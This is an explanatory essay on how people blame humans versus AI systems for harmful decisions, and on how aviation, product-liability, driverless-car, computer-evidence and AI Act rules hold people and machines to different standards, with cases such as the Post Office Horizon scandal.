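A person can ignore a machine's advice without blaming the machine. Researchers usually study blame by giving people a *vignette*, a short invented or adapted story in which a person or a machine causes harm.

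*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments with vignettes based on real bail cases from Florida. In one, with 200 people, either an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision. In the other, with 194 people, the program or the human judge decided alone. Each participant read eight cases, half of them involving the AI, and rated several kinds of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

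Participants blamed the AI and the humans about equally, and gave them similar ratings for having caused the outcome and for owing compensation. They expected both to justify their decisions. But they thought the humans had more of a duty to do the job properly, and they praised human judges more than AI judges for good decisions. Blame was low for both, perhaps because many things besides the bail decision affect whether a defendant commits another crime. A scenario with a clearer culprit might have produced a larger difference.

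*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people. Participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted independently. They put more blame on whichever had broken a rule or norm, regardless of whether it was the person or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

Other researchers have found a double standard. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (2023), Mok, Nanda and Anderson showed people identical assessments of whether loan applicants would repay, attributed to either a human analyst or a statistical model. Participants rated the model's assessments as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret. The gap appeared after they saw a single wrong assessment, and it widened when the errors were biased against women. They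 rated an unbiased model about the same as a biased analyst.

Mok's team asked about fairness rather than blame, which may explain part of the conflict. Someone can consider a program's decision unfair and still blame the bank that bought the program. But other researchers have found that people react less strongly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which is a more direct conflict in the evidence.

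Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, help explain why the results vary. In three studies, they asked 1,153 people how much to blame an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision. The fairness of the decision mainly affected blame for the developers, and its harmfulness mainly affected blame for the users. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI system, which depended on whether a participant thought blaming a machine made sense at all. People who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the humans, and the rest mostly did not blame it. An average score for "blame on the AI" is therefore a poor measure of how serious people consider the error, because it mixes two groups who disagree about what blame is.

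Lima and colleagues also found that a simple explanation from the AI system did not change how much people blamed anyone. But participants blamed the developers and users more if the explanation showed that race or gender had decided the case.

### Blaming the person who takes over

People seem more lenient towards machines when a person was meant to step in. The legal scholar Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service about 16 accidents in which a partly automated car prompted its driver to take over and then crashed. On a scale from 0 (the driver was definitely at fault) to 100 (the AI was), their average answer was about 13. The average was similar when two other groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that created it.

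Avery varied how much warning and recent practice the driver had, and how difficult the situation was. Participants put most of the fault on the driver in every version, even when the driver had only moments to react. But these experiments don't show that people favour machines, because no participant judged a driver who had taken over from another person.

In Avery's study of 130 people, participants thought a judge making bail decisions was more at fault for following a bad recommendation if it came from an AI program than if it came from a human expert.

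*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four studies with about 1,800 people. In the story participants were given, a bank employee and a partner had processed loans together, and an audit found that their team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't say which of them was responsible. Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague, even when they imagined being the employee themselves.

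| Responsibility placed on the human, from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 | Partner is an AI | Partner is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Judge following a recommendation (Avery) | 62 | 53 |
| Bank employee, judged by others (Nyilasy and colleagues) | 64 | 55 |
| Bank employee, judged by participants imagining themselves in the role (Nyilasy and colleagues) | 56 | 45 |

The gap is moderate, at about ten points in each row. Researchers can register their plans in advance to prevent themselves from choosing whichever analysis gives the strongest result. Nyilasy and colleagues did not do this, but the effect appeared in all four of their studies.

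The two papers explain it differently. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of moral judgment, and participants in the bail study did assign more fault to those they considered more capable of it. Nyilasy and colleagues' evidence suggests that participants saw the AI as less free to choose what it did. They found no sign that blame depended on whether people think the AI has a mind, an explanation similar to Avery's. If they are right about freedom, blame may shift towards AI agents as companies give them more freedom to act.

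Meier's participants showed no such leniency towards machines, probably because the person and the machine in those stories acted independently. Edmond Awad and colleagues found both patterns in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). When only one of the two erred, people blamed that one more, whether it was the driver or the car. When both erred, they blamed the car less than they would have blamed a human driver in its place.

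The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company could exploit this by keeping a person nominally in charge of decisions that nobody could check in time. Amazon may have been correct when it attributed an outage involving its AI agent to user error, but the experiments suggest that the public will accept such explanations too easily.

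Telling people about the problems with handovers may be a remedy. In a further study with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage, and that half divided the fault between the judge and the AI almost equally. However, they were told explicitly that handovers set people up to fail, so some may have given the answer this suggested. In a real trial, lawyers for the two sides would also dispute the information.

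### Whether the experiments predict real behaviour

The experiments on advice are more realistic than those on blame, because many participants could gain or lose money by their choice. The experiments on blame mostly asked online volunteers to judge an incident described in a paragraph. Real jurors hear evidence for days, discuss it with each other and know that somebody will have to pay.

The few real cases fit the experiments loosely. After the Tempe crash, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. This is weak evidence of bias, because the operator had been watching a television show. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault for a fatal crash to a driver who had reached for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and 33 percent to Tesla. The driver got the larger share, as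 in Avery's experiments, but Tesla's share was about twice what Avery's participants would have suggested.

The public can also react far more strongly than vignettes show. Lima and colleagues (2023) mention that people attacked driverless cars after the death in Tempe.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

People may want a machine to be much safer than a person before they will use it, even if they blame it no more for its errors. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three studies of attitudes to driverless cars, with 4,566 participants. Participants were reluctant to use the cars unless they were extremely safe, a standard the researchers thought might be unrealistic. The researchers attributed this reluctance to algorithm aversion and to the *better-than-average effect*, people's tendency to rate themselves above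 average, and found both hard to overcome.

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for an earlier paper, also called *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They estimated that driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, with 75 to 80 percent less risk, for people to tolerate them as readily. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so by that measure its cars already meet the standard, although nobody can yet say the same about deaths.

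People may also ask for more in a survey than they require in practice. Many passengers already ride in Waymo's cars without waiting for proof about death rates. But those passengers chose to ride, so we can infer little from their choice about the views of people who avoid the cars or have to share the road with them.

### Which reasons for asking more hold up

Overrating one's own skill is a poor reason to ask more of a machine. A driver who wrongly believes she has half the average crash rate will reject a car that is 40 percent safer than the average driver, and be in more danger as a result. But another driver who believes this may be right. Suppose 90 drivers have one crash each over some long period and 10 reckless ones have 11 each. The average is two, so 90 percent of the drivers have half the average rate. A careful driver would be right to want a car more than twice as safe as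 the average driver before letting it drive. A regulator deciding for everyone should still count the crashes that the reckless drivers would avoid.

The participants in the 2015 experiments who gave up on the model after seeing it err may also have assumed that a program which errs once will keep erring. That assumption is sometimes sensible, because faulty ordinary software will usually fail again in the same conditions, whereas a person may learn from the mistake. But some of those participants had seen 15 results from both the model and themselves, which was better evidence than any one mistake, and they still chose the less accurate forecaster.

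Wide use is a better reason to judge machines more harshly, because copies of one program can fail together. This supports strict safeguards against joint failures, such as staged releases and ways to stop every copy quickly. But it isn't a reason to distrust a model that a single office uses to rank applicants, and it doesn't explain the harsher ratings in Mok's experiment, where participants judged the same loan assessments one at a time.

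Opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a machine reached its decision, is a reasonable concern when somebody has to check or challenge the decision. It matters less when many results are available and we only need to know how often the machine is right. People also overestimate how much harder machines are to understand. Mok's participants called the model harder to interpret although the assessments they saw were identical, so some of the difference came from the label alone. People can't always explain their own decisions accurately either. Lima's participants in 2021 wanted reasons from both humans and machines, and a rule requiring reasons for every serious decision would provide them without a double standard.

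Machines can't answer for their mistakes, which is also a sound reason to demand more from the companies behind them. An AI program has no money, so if it owed compensation, as some participants said it should, someone else would have to pay. The experiments on handovers suggest that, without a clear rule, people will assign much of the responsibility to the nearest employee. If a grid company gave an operator ten seconds to approve an AI system's action and the action blacked out a city, many people would blame the operator, even though the company had set the time limit.

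## What law and regulators require of people and of machines

Governments can decide by law who is responsible for an accident, rather than leaving blame to the public's instincts. They can also set the standards a person or machine must be shown to meet before doing dangerous work. Governments wrote these rules at different times and for different purposes, so some are stricter for machines and others for people.

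### Aircraft systems and pilots

Aviation regulators require that any system failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains that this means a failure so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. The limit is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit partly from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for fewer than one serious accident from system failures in ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last step was to assume that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and to allow each one a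 hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours.

Designers must also assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however reliable it is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guide for manufacturers, adds they should allow for further failures on the same flight, including latent ones, unless the combination is extremely improbable.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves. They can't do this for new software, and testing it for long enough to confirm one failure in a billion hours is impractical. Regulators therefore accept software on the strength of how rigorously its developers worked. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets a level for each program according to the worst effect its failure could have:

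| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives developers must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D | 26 |

Developers have to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. At level A, someone independent has to verify 30 of the 71 objectives, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can show this. Meeting all the objectives doesn't establish a failure rate, and the standard contains no claim that it does. Regulators rely instead on a judgment that careful development leaves few dangerous faults.

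The level also depends on what designers expect the crew to do. Boeing classed a false MCAS command in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it expected the pilots to counter it. That assumption was wrong, which made the limit on the system too lenient.

No regulator sets a maximum rate of fatal mistakes for pilots. In the United States, an applicant for an airline pilot's certificate normally needs 1,500 hours of flying and must pass written and practical tests. Regular simulator checks follow. By the 3/T rule, 1,500 hours without a serious mistake would support a claim of fewer than one serious mistake per 500 hours. Regulators can accept such a short record because they know how thousands of other people with the same training have performed, and because airliners carry two pilots.

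The written standard is far stricter for software than for pilots, but in practice both qualify mainly through their preparation. An AI model fits neither the software route nor the pilot route well, because engineers can't trace its billions of parameters back to individual requirements, and nobody has decades of records on how similar models behave in flight.

### Careless people and defective products

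When a person injures someone by mistake, the victim usually has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the person failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A careful surgeon whose operation goes wrong normally owes nothing. Under strict liability for defective products, the victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software, for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

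If a radiologist and an AI program both miss a tumour that most competent radiologists would also have missed, the patient has no case against the radiologist. A case against the program's developer depends on how much safety patients are entitled to expect, and the directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. A court that compared the program with a competent radiologist might find no defect. The directive is stricter on developers because patients needn't prove carelessness, but it doesn't treat every wrong answer as a defect.

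It also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. They also escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. AI developers may use this defence often, since no existing test can find every rare error.

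The directive also counters the tendency to blame whoever took over from the machine, because a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim on the grounds that a third party contributed. If an operator had ten seconds to stop a defective AI system and failed, someone injured in the resulting blackout could still claim the full amount from the developer. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for business, and loss of private data. A factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on other law.

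A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer too. A hospital that built its own AI could therefore be liable for a defect it had taken every care to prevent, while it would usually be liable for its doctors' mistakes only if they had been careless. This is an example of what Castro calls pro-human bias, because using the AI could cost the hospital more even if the AI were more accurate than the doctors. The usual defence of strict liability is that the manufacturer is best placed to correct the product and can spread the cost of accidents over everyone who buys it. That defence is stronger for a large AI developer than for a single hospital.

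Britain has left the EU and has its own 1987 law, which applies strict liability to "goods or electricity". According to Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026), this wording excludes many modern digital systems. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, has proposed adding software and AI and expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Until the law changes, someone injured by a downloaded program will generally have to prove negligence, just as they would against a person.

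### Driverless cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to holding people and machines to the same standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Act requires a *statement of safety principles* designed to make driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

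The Act still requires slightly more of driverless cars than of new drivers, who don't have to improve road safety. The principles must also be designed to make the roads safer than they would be without driverless cars, and the government must assess the cars' performance every year.

The rules that apply the standard are unfinished. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out draft principles for comment in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents.

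When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. In its latest consultation, the Department for Transport cites DG Cities research that found a higher standard could significantly increase public support. But the department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that imposing one would delay the safety benefits, and that a United Nations regulation expected in early 2027 uses much the same wording as the Act.

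The first objection also applies to the chosen standard, because "careful and competent" isn't defined by a crash rate. The draft principles instead describe behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority faced the same problem and has used the example of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

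The department expects that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for everyday traffic. But in the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars waited cautiously at dark traffic lights, and hundreds of them blocked the streets. A driving test for one car would not have revealed that problem.

While an authorised car is driving itself, the Act also makes the company behind it responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences. The draft principles don't cover the moment when the car hands control back, which the department has left to other rules.

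### Computer evidence and the Post Office

English criminal courts treat computers more leniently than people. A witness has to give evidence under oath and answer questions about it, and the jury need not believe any of it. But courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. According to EWI, a British organisation for expert witnesses, if the defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

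The law was once closer to the opposite, because an Act of 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Critics found this impractical as computers spread, and Parliament abolished the requirement in 1999. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to that change.

In the same year, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, across its branches. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon recorded. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data. Courts overturned some of the convictions, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed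 most of the others with a single Act. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

It is reasonable to presume that computers work for most records, because most computers work most of the time, but much less reasonable for the records that lead to prosecutions. Suppose that in a year a system wrongly reports a large shortfall at one branch in 1,000, and that one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals. Across 10,000 branches, there would be ten false shortfalls and ten thefts. The system would be right about 99.9 percent of the branches, but half of the subpostmasters with reported shortfalls would be innocent.

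The subpostmasters had little chance of rebutting the presumption because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. In 2025 PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, cited this when it argued that prosecutors should have to show their software is reliable. But the presumption was only part of the cause. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and had not disclosed what it knew about Horizon's problems. With those records, some defendants could have challenged the evidence even under the presumption.

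Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice sought views on changing the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 this was still marked as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the ministry had not yet published its conclusions. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in March 2026, but withdrew her amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

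The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes those rules, agreed in June that the rules could not determine whether a court admits expert evidence, because judges decide that under the common law. If the same is true of computer evidence, the committee could make that evidence easier to challenge but could not abolish the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, accepted in the March debate that the planned approach would leave the presumption in place.

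The main argument for keeping it is that computers are involved in so much evidence that requiring proof for every phone record or breath test could slow the courts badly. The ministry wants any change to cover only evidence that software generates, not what a device merely records. Lord Arbuthnot replied that other countries manage with stricter rules. According to a letter from the minister that he described, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts rely on a system's output only if it has passed formal tests.

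A proposed rule for American federal courts would require a machine's output, when offered as evidence without a human expert, to meet reliability standards like those for an expert's testimony. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the federal rules committee paused its draft after dozens of critical comments and arranged to discuss it with specialists in October. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because judges can already apply the existing standards for experts.

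### Rules that require a person

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used in supplying electricity. Under Article 14, developers have to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, reject their output and stop them. Under the same article, overseers should also be aware of automation bias. Companies that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

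Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and resistance to faults and cyberattacks. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no error rate and doesn't require a comparison with human performance. Article 14 also doesn't require a test of how many mistakes an overseer catches, although evidence from accidents and experiments gives good reason to want one.

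Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

In the United States, mandatory standards that followed the 2003 blackout require grid companies to staff their control rooms with certified operators. Operators must pass an exam and keep their certification current with further training. At companies responsible for the most critical parts of the grid, that training includes practising emergencies on a simulator or something similar, which FirstEnergy's operators had never done. As with pilots, nobody has to show how rarely an operator makes mistakes.

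An AI system can't hold this certificate, so a grid company can't put one in charge of the control room, however well it performs. But the certified operator may use software for almost anything, and no American authority certifies control-room software by how rigorously it was developed, as aviation regulators do for aircraft software. One standard requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm system has failed, as FirstEnergy's did, but it came into force only in 2018.

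A rule that requires a human operator can make it easier for a company to introduce unreliable AI. If the law treats the operator as the decision-maker, the company has less need to prove that its AI is reliable.

### One standard for both?

Castro's proposal would replace much of this with a single standard of outcome for people and machines. It makes little difference to somebody injured in a crash whether a person or a program was driving. Different standards can also push companies towards the more dangerous option if its rules are easier. Under a common standard, regulators would also have to measure how people perform, which they seldom do now. Some innocent people would probably have stayed out of prison if English courts had asked the same questions about Horizon as they would about a human bookkeeper.

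The aircraft figures suggest that a common standard for people and machines would be either too lenient for the machines or impossible for the people to meet. In the records behind the one-in-a-billion limit, aircraft systems caused a tenth of serious accidents, and everything else, including pilots' mistakes, caused the rest. If regulators had allowed the systems to cause as many accidents as everything else did, they would have accepted about nine times as many from the systems. They were stricter because engineers could build safer systems than that.

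Large blackouts are also too rare for a regulator to judge anyone by results. The regulator would have to go back to examining how the company had built the system or trained the staff, and it can't examine both in the same way.

A single average would also miss joint failures, like those of the identical models in 100 control rooms. A standard could account for these without mentioning AI, by limiting how much harm any single mistake may do. The rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one line already does this, whether a storm, a technician or a program disconnects the line.
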